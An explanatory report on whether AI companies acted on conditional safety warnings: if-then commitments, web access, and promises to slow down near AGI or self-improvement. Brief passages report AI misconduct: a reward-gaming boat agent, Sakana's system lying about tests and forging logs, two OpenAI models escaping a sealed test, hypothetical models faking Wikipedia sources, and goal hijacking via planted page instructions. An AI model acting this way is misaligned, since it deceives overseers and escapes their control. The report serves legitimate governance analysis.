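# Did AI developers act on the conditional warnings they voiced years earlier?

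## What a conditional warning is and how to check one

Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build large general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models. For more than a decade, AI leaders have said publicly that this technology could become dangerous. Their warnings have often been conditional: once AI can do some particular thing, developers should slow down, keep a product back or bring in outside reviewers. AI has advanced quickly since then, and many of these warnings can now be checked by asking whether the condition was met and whether developers took the precaution.

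A conditional warning is a public statement that if AI reaches some point, a stated kind of caution should follow. Checking one requires identifying the speaker, the condition, the caution and the scope. The speaker matters because a chief executive's remark on a podcast does not commit a company the way a board-approved policy does. The condition is usually an ability that AI does not yet have. The caution might be a pause, a withheld release or an outside review. The scope is who should act, whether the speaker's own company, the whole field or governments.

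Readers can easily overlook who was supposed to act on a warning. A founder who said that governments should halt AI research at some point did not break a promise by continuing when governments did nothing, but it is fair to ask whether the founder pressed them to act or lobbied them not to.

### Four strengths of statement

Conditional warnings also differ in how far they bind the people who make them. A prediction ("labs will slow down when AI gets that good") binds them least. A recommendation is about what other people should do. A statement of intent describes the speaker's own plan, and a written commitment is a published policy that states such a plan as an obligation.

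In *A simple theory of promising*, the philosopher Owens (2006) compares what people morally owe others when they predict, decide or promise that they will do something. In his example, an organiser is filling a coach to a demonstration and wants to know whether to keep a seat for a friend. If the friend only predicts that he will come, he owes the organiser honesty, reasonable grounds and a timely warning if the prediction starts to look wrong. If he announces that he has decided to come, he owes much the same. Only a promise obliges him to turn up, and warning the organiser that he may not come does not release him from it.

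On Owens's account, nobody can promise by accident, because the speaker must intend to take on the obligation. Owens also reports Atiyah's contrary view that a promise holds whenever the speaker behaved in a way that others could reasonably take as binding. If an executive says that an old remark only described his thinking at the time, that settles whether he made a promise on Owens's account, but not on Atiyah's if employees or officials had good reason to hear one.

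In a written policy, the verb is a better guide to the strength of a commitment than the speaker's state of mind. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies revise their safety policies, ranks "must" and "will" as strongest, followed by "intend" and "aim", then "may" and "could", and finally "recommend". A plain description of practice, such as "we test every model before release", also ranks as strongest because it reads as a standing commitment in a policy document.

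### From remarks to if-then commitments

In the 2010s, conditional warnings mostly appeared in interviews, talks and essays, where nobody had to explain how to tell when the condition had been met. Companies began putting them into written policies in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that works on testing AI models, introduced the idea that year, according to its own history in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first company policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write similar policies, to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve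 had published policies.

The policies are built from if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, described in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay release or further development if necessary. In his main example, a model can advise a malicious amateur well enough to give him a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model, or even keep it. In his notes, Karnofsky roughly defines the amateur as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and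 six months, and says a "substantial chance" might be anything above 10 percent.

A capability threshold is the level of ability at which an if-then commitment applies. A safety framework is the published document in which a company lists its thresholds and the safeguards each requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of such frameworks, but the frameworks vary. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

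A capability evaluation tests whether a model has reached a threshold or is getting close. The ideal test for Karnofsky's example would give amateurs a laboratory and the model and see whether they produced a weapon. Nobody can run that test, so developers rely mostly on simpler ones, such as hard questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not have crossed it. Some companies therefore leave a buffer by requiring the safeguards once tests suggest that the threshold is near.

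Most of these titles use the word "frontier". A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, without setting a threshold for computing power. Under both definitions, the frontier shifts as models improve, so a promise about "frontier models" made in 2023 now covers far stronger systems than existed then. The threshold in a promise tied to a named ability does not shift in this way.

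Since January 2026, California law has required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The European Union's code of practice requires its signatories to maintain one.

### The verdicts

Checking a conditional warning takes two verdicts, one on the condition and one on the promised caution.

| | Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Met | The stated event or ability has arrived |
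| | Partly met | Some of what the statement names has arrived, and some has not |
| | Not met | It has not arrived |
| | Too vague to judge | Informed people could know all the facts and still disagree |
| Caution | Carried out | The speaker did what the statement describes, in time |
| | Partly carried out | The speaker did some of it |
| | Late | The speaker did it, but only after the step it should have preceded |
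| | Absent | The condition arrived and the speaker did not act |
| | Withdrawn before the test came | The speaker dropped or loosened the promise before the condition arrived |

Until its condition is met, a conditional warning does not call for caution, so a lack of caution is not evidence that the developer ignored it. An escape clause can have the same effect. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests that early commitments might release a company from its promise if a rival that does not follow such limits is close to building more capable models. A company that properly invokes such a clause has kept its commitment as written, even if the commitment was weak.

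The scheme borrows from political scientists, who have spent decades checking whether parties keep their election promises. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), in *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges*, examined 18,743 pledges from twelve countries, and the version published in 2017 covered more than 20,000. They count a statement as a pledge only if evidence could show whether the action or outcome happened. "We will ensure that our government shows respect for families" fails this test despite its firm wording, while a milder "we support" passes if what follows is specific enough. How strongly an AI company words a statement is likewise separate from whether the statement can be tested.

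In one of their reliability checks, seven researchers used the same evidence to rate forty pledges as fully, partially or not fulfilled, and any two of them agreed 93 percent of the time on average. In another, nine researchers had to identify the pledges in part of a Canadian manifesto, and average agreement was 74 percent. People find it harder to agree on what someone promised than on whether they did it, and AI executives' remarks are mostly worded more loosely than manifestos.

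"Withdrawn before the test came" needs its own verdict because it is neither keeping a promise nor, in the ordinary sense, breaking one. If the original was a statement of intent, then on Owens's account the speaker may change course but owes people a warning. Zhu measured how well companies give that warning when they revise their frameworks. Across eight revisions that came with some published explanation, the explanation failed to identify 64 percent of the material changes on a strict count and 30 percent on a lenient one. The counts differ only in how they treat changes that the company mentioned as a class, for example by writing in a changelog that procedural commitments had changed without listing which ones. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. Language models did the cross-checking and disagreed most about the changes mentioned as a class, so the range is more informative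 than either figure alone.

### One sentence, several verdicts

An invented example shows how much the interpretation of a warning matters. In 2017 the head of an AI company says, "If systems can do a chemist's job, we should be careful." Eight years later the company has a model that matches professional chemists on written exams and can plan the synthesis of most common compounds. About one plan in five would fail, so a chemist still has to check them all, and the model cannot run a laboratory. Before release the company spends a month testing whether the model will help people make poisons, as it has done with every model for years. It then releases the model on schedule.

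On a loose reading, "a chemist's job" means a good part of the work chemists do at a desk, and "careful" means taking some safety measure. AI can now do that work and the company took such a measure, so the condition is met and the company acted on its warning. On a strict reading, the job also includes bench work and requires an error rate that an employer would accept. AI doesn't meet that condition yet, so the company doesn't yet have to act.

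Both readings clear the company, but one way of mixing them does not. If the condition is read loosely but "careful" has to mean more than the company's routine, the condition is met and the company has not been careful. A critic will tend to choose that combination and the company's press office one of the others, and none of these combinations gets a fact wrong. The word "we" is also ambiguous, since the speaker may have meant chemists, the industry or everybody.

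The sentence alone isn't enough to tell which reading is right. Unless the speaker said elsewhere what would meet the condition, the verdict has to be "too vague to judge". "Partly met" doesn't apply, because the condition isn't stated as separate parts that could each be met.

A useful check is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", which the guide *‘Operationalizable’ questions* recommends to people who write questions for forecasters. A question passes if someone who could see the future could give it a definite answer. The invented warning would pass if it read more like this: "If an outside laboratory tries a hundred of our model's synthesis plans and ninety succeed, we will not release the model until a second outside group has tested it for help with poisons and published the results." Very few executives talk this way in interviews, and it would be unreasonable to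 expect them to, so a reader judging their warnings has to supply much of this detail.

### Traps in judging

Critics of AI companies look for broken promises, and even an accurate collection of those cannot show how often companies break their word. News coverage of election pledges gives an idea of how misleading such a selection can be. Müller (2020) analysed more than 430,000 statements about political commitments in 22 newspapers from Australia, Canada, Ireland and the United Kingdom. The papers covered broken promises 2 to 2.5 times as often as kept ones, and two British tabloids, the Sun and the Daily Mirror, did so 3.5 to 4 times as often. A reader who relied on the tabloids would think most pledges were broken, yet in the data of Thomson and colleagues, British governing parties at least partly fulfilled 86 percent of theirs. The two studies cover different sets of elections, and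 one broken pledge on tax may well deserve more attention than ten kept ones on fisheries.

Readers are biased too. *Asymmetric Accountability* found in two survey experiments, with 13,000 and 10,000 participants, that broken pledges often affect people's view of a government more than fulfilled ones do.

Kept promises are probably even less visible in AI than in politics, because a new law leaves a public record, while a company's decision not to release a model may leave none. The best protection against overlooking kept promises is to settle the list of statements before looking up what happened.

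People can also invent promises in hindsight. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes what a cautious person would have written in 2020, for example that developers should pause if AI shows what looks like deceptive behaviour. It argues that models have since met or nearly met all the conditions on its list, so companies should pause now. That may be a good argument about prudence, but it isn't evidence about follow-through, because no company had agreed to the list.

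Vague caution favours the companies. Every large developer does some testing, so almost any firm can show that it was "careful". Tetlock's complaint about forecasters, quoted in *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*, applies here: "Fuzzy thinking can never be proven wrong." But some statements are vaguer than others. *Deep Ordinal Regression for Pledge Specificity Prediction* (2019), which graded the pledges in 22 Australian manifestos, gives "We will put our country first" a 2 for specificity, and a 6 to pledges that name a means without the details. "We should be careful" is about as vague as the first, while "We will bring in outside reviewers" is closer to the second, and a reader can at least check whether the company did so.

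The hardest problem is telling whether a company took precautions because of its promise or would have taken them anyway. Thomson and colleagues found that opposition parties in Germany saw 45 percent of their pledges at least partly fulfilled, in part because some pledges concern things that any government would do. An AI company likewise has reasons to test its models besides an old promise, including customers, reputation and now the law in California. It is also possible to miss a promise's effect, because a promise can change a company's behaviour long before its condition is met. Anthropic has said that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of having the required safeguards ready in time, which is the company's own account but a plausible one. Evidence that a promise made a difference has to come from a company departing from its routine to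 its own disadvantage, such as by postponing a launch while competitors went ahead.

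## Early warnings about AI that learns from the internet and acts on it

In the first half of the 2010s, AI laboratories mostly trained their systems on games, labelled pictures and recorded speech. Nobody had a system that could read the internet broadly, let alone do much on it, so lab leaders could discuss the idea without discussing their own products. Some of them added a warning, usually a vague one.

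### Suleyman in London, June 2015

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. In June 2015 he spoke at a Bloomberg conference on AI, mostly to reassure people. The Guardian reported that he dismissed as absurd the idea of a machine "vacuuming up all the knowledge in the world" and then making its own decisions. He also said that if people feared losing control of such systems, "we should slow down their use and implementation".

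In Business Insider's account of the talk, Suleyman described AI as a tool "that we control and that we direct, whose capabilities we limit", much like a washing machine or a tractor. He thought existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity, had become a distraction from the core ethical and safety issues. He also spent several minutes on slides about natural disasters.

Suleyman's condition is too vague to judge, because he did not say how much fear, or what kind, would meet it. If a few worried people were enough, it had been met before he spoke, since Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, and Bill Gates had both already voiced concern about AI. He can hardly have meant that, and perhaps he meant widespread fear or fear backed by good evidence. The caution is clearer, because slowing "use and implementation" means holding products back while research continues. Google has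 kept putting stronger models into its products, so anyone who thinks public worry has since met Suleyman's condition would have to conclude that the caution is absent.

After the talk, someone asked Suleyman about the ethics board that Google had created for DeepMind. He would not name its members but said, "We will make it public in due course." This was a firmer commitment than his remark about slowing down because it was unconditional. Three years later, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, praised Google in an interview for agreeing to the board but still did not name its members.

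### Altman's air gap

Sam Altman proposed more definite measures in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, an essay he wrote in 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and had not yet co-founded OpenAI. In the first part, which the forum post *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reprints, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The second part suggested rules for governments to make. They could allow development "beyond a certain checkpoint" only on airgapped computers, which have no connection to any outside network. They could also require outside reviews of parts of the code and a human decision before self-improving software took each further step. Altman doubted that this would prevent anything except accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link, but he thought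 it worth trying.

Altman's air gap proposal is the strictest of the early proposals about web access, because an airgapped system cannot reach the internet. But he never said at what checkpoint the air gap should become mandatory, and he conceded that readers would find his ideas not nearly specific enough. His condition is also too vague to judge. Altman wanted governments to impose the restriction, and a commenter under the forum post noted that the regulation he wanted had never come. Some regulation has come since, such as the California law, but it falls far short of requiring an air gap.

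The people Altman thanked for reading drafts included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who later worked on if-then commitments. So two people who went on to shape company safety policies had come across the idea of offline development by 2015.

When OpenAI launched that December, Andrej Karpathy, one of its first researchers, sounded more relaxed. Fan (2015), in *Inside OpenAI*, asked him whether AI research needed restraints, and he replied, "No, not top-down, at least right now." When asked about OpenAI coming upon an algorithm that could lead to superintelligence, he committed only to discussing it: "We'd have to talk about it."

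### A remark with no traceable original

Perhaps nobody gave the warning that would best suit this subject, which is that we should be careful if systems ever learn open-endedly from the web. It sounds like something DeepMind would have said in the 2010s, but it has no traceable original, so nobody should present it as a quotation or hold a particular person to it.

Some of the most likely sources contain no warning about AI that learns from the internet and acts on it. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) wrote that the benefits of AI would depend on people applying it with care, but they did not mention the web. Ford (2018) interviewed Hassabis at length for *Architects of Intelligence* and gave him a natural opening by asking how children learn from the world without a teacher, but Hassabis talked about curiosity and dopamine. Ford's 23 interviewees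 did not include Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, or Ilya Sutskever, then a leading researcher at OpenAI. In DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis*, a 2019 podcast interview, Hassabis said that nobody could yet use AI systems for anything very dangerous, and that people should use the time to work out principles. He did not mention learning from the web there either.

The closest match in wording comes from a later source, Time's January 2023 profile *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, in which Hassabis says of very powerful technologies that "we need to be careful". He was talking about AI in general and urging his competitors to take more care. This is a guess, but someone could easily have misremembered that sentence as part of Suleyman's image of the vacuum cleaner.

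By then, OpenAI researchers had published a more precise warning about the web than any of these, alongside a system that used the web.

### From web text to web agents

"Learning from the internet" covers several quite different things, and they arrived years apart.

| Step | Early example | What the model can change |
|---|---|---|
| Training on stored copies of web text | GPT-3, 2020 | Nothing outside the training run |
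| Browsing live pages | WebGPT, 2021 | Very little, since it only searches and follows links |
| Acting on live sites | Games and simple web tasks by 2017, consumer products from 2024 | Orders, messages, accounts, other people's pages |
| Learning after release | Unsolved in early 2026 | All of that, and its own abilities |

#### Stored copies

Large language models first learned from stored copies of web pages that engineers had collected and filtered. Training adjusts a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts the stored text well, and engineers freeze the weights before release. Learning this way affects nothing outside the computers used for training, and people can, at least in principle, check the material beforehand.

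GPT-3 was more or less half of the absurd machine Suleyman had described. OpenAI had trained it on a large share of the public web, but it made no decisions of its own. The best-known precaution of these years, OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, responded to fears that people would misuse the text it generated. It had little to do with the model's training on web text.

#### Browsing

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only browser. The model issued commands to search, find a word on a page or quote a passage, then wrote an answer with citations. According to OpenAI's announcement, evaluators preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time.

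WebGPT had live access to the web during both training and use, and the researchers devoted a section of their paper to the risks. They wrote that if the model could fill in forms, it could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its answer. Even if no human demonstrator had ever done this, the model might stumble on it, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a good score, would then probably make it a habit.

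"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" rated the risk of giving its model web access as very low. The browser could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and the model seemed far too weak to get around those limits. As models become more capable, the paper argued, the burden of proof should rise "for giving them access to the web, even at train time". It suggested tripwire tests to detect early on whether a model was exploiting its access. OpenAI made a similar point in its announcement and added that it was working on internal safeguards. The Decoder repeated the warning in its coverage.

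The researchers' best model learned by imitating human demonstrations, not by trial and error with a live internet connection, the kind of training that worried them. It wrote 64 answers to each question, a second model trained on human preferences picked one, and the results beat the human demonstrators. Adding reinforcement learning to this brought little benefit. Other versions in the same study did learn by trial and error with a live connection.

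Several companies were giving their models some access to the web around this time. VentureBeat reported that Meta's BlenderBot 2.0 and Google's LaMDA looked things up online, and noted that the live web is less curated than a fixed training set. Jacob Hilton, one of the WebGPT researchers, has said that a chat version he worked on eventually became ChatGPT. In March 2023, ChatGPT still had no internet access, as Willison explained to users who thought it was reading their links. Microsoft's Bing chatbot could read pages, but only from stored snapshots, and a Bing executive confirmed that it made no live requests. He attributed this to how the search index worked and did not describe it as a safety measure. By October 2023, ChatGPT could also browse the web with Bing (Fortune, 2023).

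The 2021 warning was about a model exploiting the web, whereas *Navigating the Risks* (2024), a survey of threats to AI agents, deals largely with attackers using the web to exploit a model. WebGPT did not clean the pages it read, so an attacker could plant instructions in one and replace the user's goal with another, which security researchers call goal hijacking. According to the survey, WebGPT had no defence against this. A burden of proof that covered only the model's own conduct would have missed the problem.

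The condition in the WebGPT warning is met, because models are now far more capable than GPT-3. Whether developers have exercised the recommended caution is harder to judge, but they seem to have done so partly. They test strong models much more than they did in 2021, and they run some of those tests offline, with mixed success. In July 2026, according to the University of Sydney, two OpenAI models got out of a sealed test and onto the open internet. But a burden of proof means that someone must show access to be safe before it is granted. Companies mostly set their capability thresholds for dangerous abilities, and they rarely require evidence of safety before giving a model web access. Nakano and colleagues wrote "should" to recommend a practice to the field, so this shortfall is less serious than a broken promise.

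#### Acting on live sites

AI agents were using web browsers before they could read well. OpenAI's Universe, an early training platform, showed agents the pixels on a browser's screen so that they could play thousands of Flash games and attempt simple tasks on web pages. Amodei, who worked at OpenAI at the time, told Wiblin (2017) in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* that he had been excited about Universe as a place to study safety. Researchers could train an agent on one racing game and see how it misbehaved in the next. In one boat race, the agent earned points for hitting targets along the course, so instead of finishing the race, it circled a small lagoon full of them.

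This is an argument for letting weak systems act on the internet early, while their mistakes are harmless. Hilton later made much the same case for WebGPT, saying that most of its benefit was practice. The argument is consistent with the 2021 warning, under which weak models could use the web but strong ones would need more proof. OpenAI was already scaling back Universe by 2017 because it was awkward to train on.

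Agents that click and type on ordinary users' behalf came much later. Anthropic released a public test version in October 2024, and OpenAI followed with Operator in January 2025. OpenAI designed Operator so that users would confirm important steps, such as placing an order, and enter passwords themselves. Such measures mainly protect users from an agent's mistakes and do less to protect other people from users who misuse the agent.

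A month after Operator appeared, Hassabis explained in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) why companies would go further. "Powerful agentic systems are going to be built," he said, because they would be more useful, both economically and for science. He is probably right, but such systems would differ considerably from his co-founder's tool "whose capabilities we limit", because their limits would depend on what customers and scientists find useful.

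Few people connected any of this to an earlier warning. In their section on web access, Nakano and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a science-fiction novel, but no statement by a lab leader. Hilton did return to his own warning. In Patrick's *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, Hilton imagines a distant successor, "GPT-10", that edits Wikipedia to make a wrong answer look right. When people block the edits, it breaks into Wikipedia's servers. He calls a later stage of the story contrived, and he tells the story to explain why researchers should practise on weaker models first.

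### Models that keep learning

In continual learning, a model keeps changing its weights after release, using whatever it encounters. A browsing model can use a page only while it works on a task. It may save notes for later, but its weights don't change. People easily confuse the two because a browsing model also seems to pick up new things.

Safety testing relies on a model staying the same after it is tested. If a developer tests a model in March and releases it unchanged in April, the results describe the model people are using. A model that keeps learning could gain a dangerous ability in June, or lose a restraint its developer had trained into it, and the March results would no longer apply. This would especially weaken if-then commitments, since a model could cross a capability threshold while millions of people were already using it.

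The developer would also lose much of its control over the training material. Engineers can filter a stored copy of the web, at least roughly, but anyone can publish a page that a model learning from the live web might find. A model that also acted online would produce some of its own training material, because its posts and edits would become part of the web it learned from. Some versions of WebGPT learned from live pages to a limited extent during training, but OpenAI trained them for a fixed period and gave them only a very limited browser.

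In early 2026 Hassabis told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet", and he listed it among the problems that would keep his team busy. The verdict for early 2026 is therefore "not met", but it is provisional now, in December, because his statement is most of a year old.

If someone did once give the half-remembered warning about open-ended learning from the web, whether its condition has been met depends on what "learn" means. Read loosely, the condition was met by 2020, when models had trained on a large part of the web. A strict reading requires a system that keeps learning from the live web without a fixed end, which researchers had not achieved when Hassabis spoke.

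The Japanese company Sakana has shown what the caution might look like. It built the Darwin Goedel Machine, an experimental system that rewrites its own code, and ran it in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with "strictly limited" web access, Fortune (2025) reported. The team had reason to be wary, because the system sometimes lied about having run tests on its code and forged the logs to match. But Sakana gave up little by keeping a research prototype mostly offline. Nobody yet knows whether a company would do the same with a popular assistant, which would mean giving up a great deal.

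### Did they mean a stronger system?

DeepMind's founders can fairly answer critics of these remarks that they had in mind a stronger system than any that has arrived. Suleyman's absurd machine took in all the world's knowledge and decided for itself what to do with it. In their 2015 essay, Hassabis and colleagues denied that human-level AI was just around the corner and expected the remaining problems to take a generation of researchers. Altman was writing about superhuman machines, and Nakano and colleagues about "much more capable models" than their own. In 2025 Hassabis still made that distinction, saying that "today's AI systems" did not warrant a pause, according to Windows Central's *Google's DeepMind CEO lists 2 AGI existential risks to society*.

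This is a fair reading of what they said, and they held this view from the start, so it cannot be an excuse made up afterwards. But "today's systems" were Atari players in 2015 and web agents in 2025. Unless a speaker names the ability that would change his mind, his listeners cannot tell when he ought to change it. Hassabis came close to naming one in the Time profile, where he said that AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage civilisation. He asked for care at that point, which is compatible with rejecting a pause two years later, because care can mean much less than a pause.

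A developer could also argue that web access was always the wrong place for a red line. A model that could do serious harm through a browser could probably also do it through the people who rely on it or the code it writes for its developers. Keeping it offline would then make it much less useful and only slightly safer, and developers would do better to work on how the model behaves. This argument seems right for very strong models. It is less convincing for the moderately capable models that companies have been releasing, because these can cause trouble on a live website but mostly could not get past a decent barrier. Actions on the web are also hard to supervise and often impossible to undo.

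The DeepMind founders' case for patience also assumed that researchers would use the time they had. In 2018 Hassabis was "very confident" that people could manage the risks, because researchers had only just begun to study how AI systems work inside. He told Ford that most of these systems would stop being black boxes over the next decade (by 2028), and that people would learn from this how to control them and what their limits were.

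## Promises to slow down as AI nears human level or improves itself

AI leaders have also talked about slowing AI development as a whole, usually as one of two events nears. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better successors with little or no human work. In the autumn of 2026, senior people at the leading companies said that AGI had perhaps arrived and that self-improvement had begun, so the time to keep their older promises of restraint is approaching.

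### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The boldest of these promises, and one of the oldest, is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. The organisations would settle the details case by case, but the Charter suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

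This clause is unusually specific because it binds OpenAI itself and its trigger includes a probability and a time limit. Its weakness is that OpenAI decides whether a competitor has the right values and takes enough care. The clause also applies only if the rival gets close "before we do", so OpenAI has no obligation while it is, or thinks it is, ahead.

Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the rival that OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting. Former OpenAI staff founded it, and it has always presented itself as the careful company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an essay critical of Anthropic, considered it to be "currently winning that AI race" by September 2026. OpenAI's president thinks AGI may already be here, so OpenAI could hardly give its closest competitor a less than even chance of reaching it within two years. But if OpenAI got there first,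 as he believes, then no rival got there before it. The condition is too vague to judge, mostly because of the adjectives "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". OpenAI has continued to compete with Anthropic.

OpenAI may no longer plan to step aside for a front-runner. Euronews (2026) reported in April that a new set of OpenAI principles had dropped the promise to do so, although the Charter on OpenAI's website still contained the clause in June. Euronews pointed to a blog post by Altman as a possible explanation. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it and that the remedy is to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. On that view, OpenAI would be wrong to back a single front-runner, which is a respectable reason for changing the policy.

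OpenAI may not have been free to change the clause. The Charter says "we commit", and in 2023 OpenAI cited the clause as one of the arrangements that aligned its incentives with a good outcome. That looks like a promise in Owens's sense, which OpenAI can't cancel by changing its mind. If the new principles replace the Charter, OpenAI withdrew the promise before the situation it covered arose; otherwise, OpenAI still has a commitment that its newer principles leave out.

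### OpenAI's plans of 2023

OpenAI cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay it published in February 2023, three months after launching ChatGPT. The essay contains several conditional warnings, and the more they would restrict the company, the more weakly OpenAI worded them. It said, without attaching a condition, that it was important for developers to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. But it said only that "at some point" it "may be important" to get an independent review before starting to train a system, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power behind new models.

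Nobody can say when "at some point" has come. OpenAI stated its intentions for its own conduct a little more firmly in another sentence, writing that it "would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the balance between the benefits and harms of its releases shifted, for instance because they helped malicious people or sped up an unsafe race. OpenAI would still be the one weighing those benefits and harms.

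In the essay, OpenAI wrote that an AGI able to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that a slower transition would be easier to make safe. It therefore thought that coordination among developers "to slow down at critical junctures" would probably be important, if only to give society time to adapt.

In May 2023 Altman took some of these ideas to a US Senate subcommittee, asking for a new agency to license the most capable models. As in his 2015 essay, he was proposing rules for governments to make.

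OpenAI has not held back on computing power. It trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips in its largest run yet. This did not break a promise, because the limit depended on an agreement among developers. Siegler (2026) pointed out in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that, as of August 2026, there was still no formal agreement to slow down.

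The record on audits is worse. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and critic of the industry, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company can favour audits while disliking a particular bill, and OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments do not yet require, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents publicly. Still, a company that recommends audits and then fights laws requiring them makes those audits less likely to happen.

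### Has AGI arrived, and has self-improvement begun?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, company president Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether this model qualified. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI showed Astra formatting a legal contract and booking a tennis court, and said it could lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. Within a week, OpenAI announced that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics.

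Brockman was launching a product, which gave him a reason to be generous in his assessment. The Charter's definition is also demanding, because it covers most economically valuable work. That includes nursing, plumbing and running a shop, which Astra cannot do. Someone who takes the definition literally would say that AGI isn't here, but if only work done at a computer counts, one could fairly say that it is here or nearly here. Several of the promises, however, apply when AGI is near, and it is hard to argue that it isn't.

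Most measurements of AI self-improvement come from the companies themselves. The fullest set is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

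One of Anthropic's tests is closer to research. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

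Claude was less good at choosing what to try. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had models suggest a next step based on the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. In June Anthropic concluded that full recursive self-improvement had not happened.

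Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It also said that Astra was the first of its models to be trained with significant supervision by other models.

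Better evidence comes from METR, which is independent of the companies, although it had to use OpenAI's data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November METR calculated that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. The calculation covers only one company, and it can't show how much of the speed-up is due to AI, since people may have had good ideas.

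Read strictly, the condition of recursive self-improvement has not been met, because Anthropic estimates that people still lead about three quarters of its research. That may change soon. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that some people expect AI to be able to train a stronger successor on its own as soon as the summer of 2027. OpenAI's 2023 essay set a lower bar, an AGI that can accelerate its own progress. That condition is partly met, because AI is clearly accelerating AI research but whether it counts as AGI is in dispute. If OpenAI meant what it wrote about "critical junctures", the present ought to count as one.

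### Asking for a brake

Anthropic concluded from its June data that the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier development, or halt it for a while. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers did the same and there were systems that let developers verify that others had slowed down. Scientific American noted that this came from one of the fastest-moving companies in the field.

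Anthropic's condition depends on what other developers do and on whether anyone can check what they do, whereas the 2018 and 2023 conditions named an ability of AI. Claude could therefore become able to build its own successor without triggering the promised caution, because rivals might not have agreed to anything. The verdict is "not met", and it could stay that way however capable the models become. Anthropic's wording, "We expect that we would", is also closer to a prediction than to a promise.

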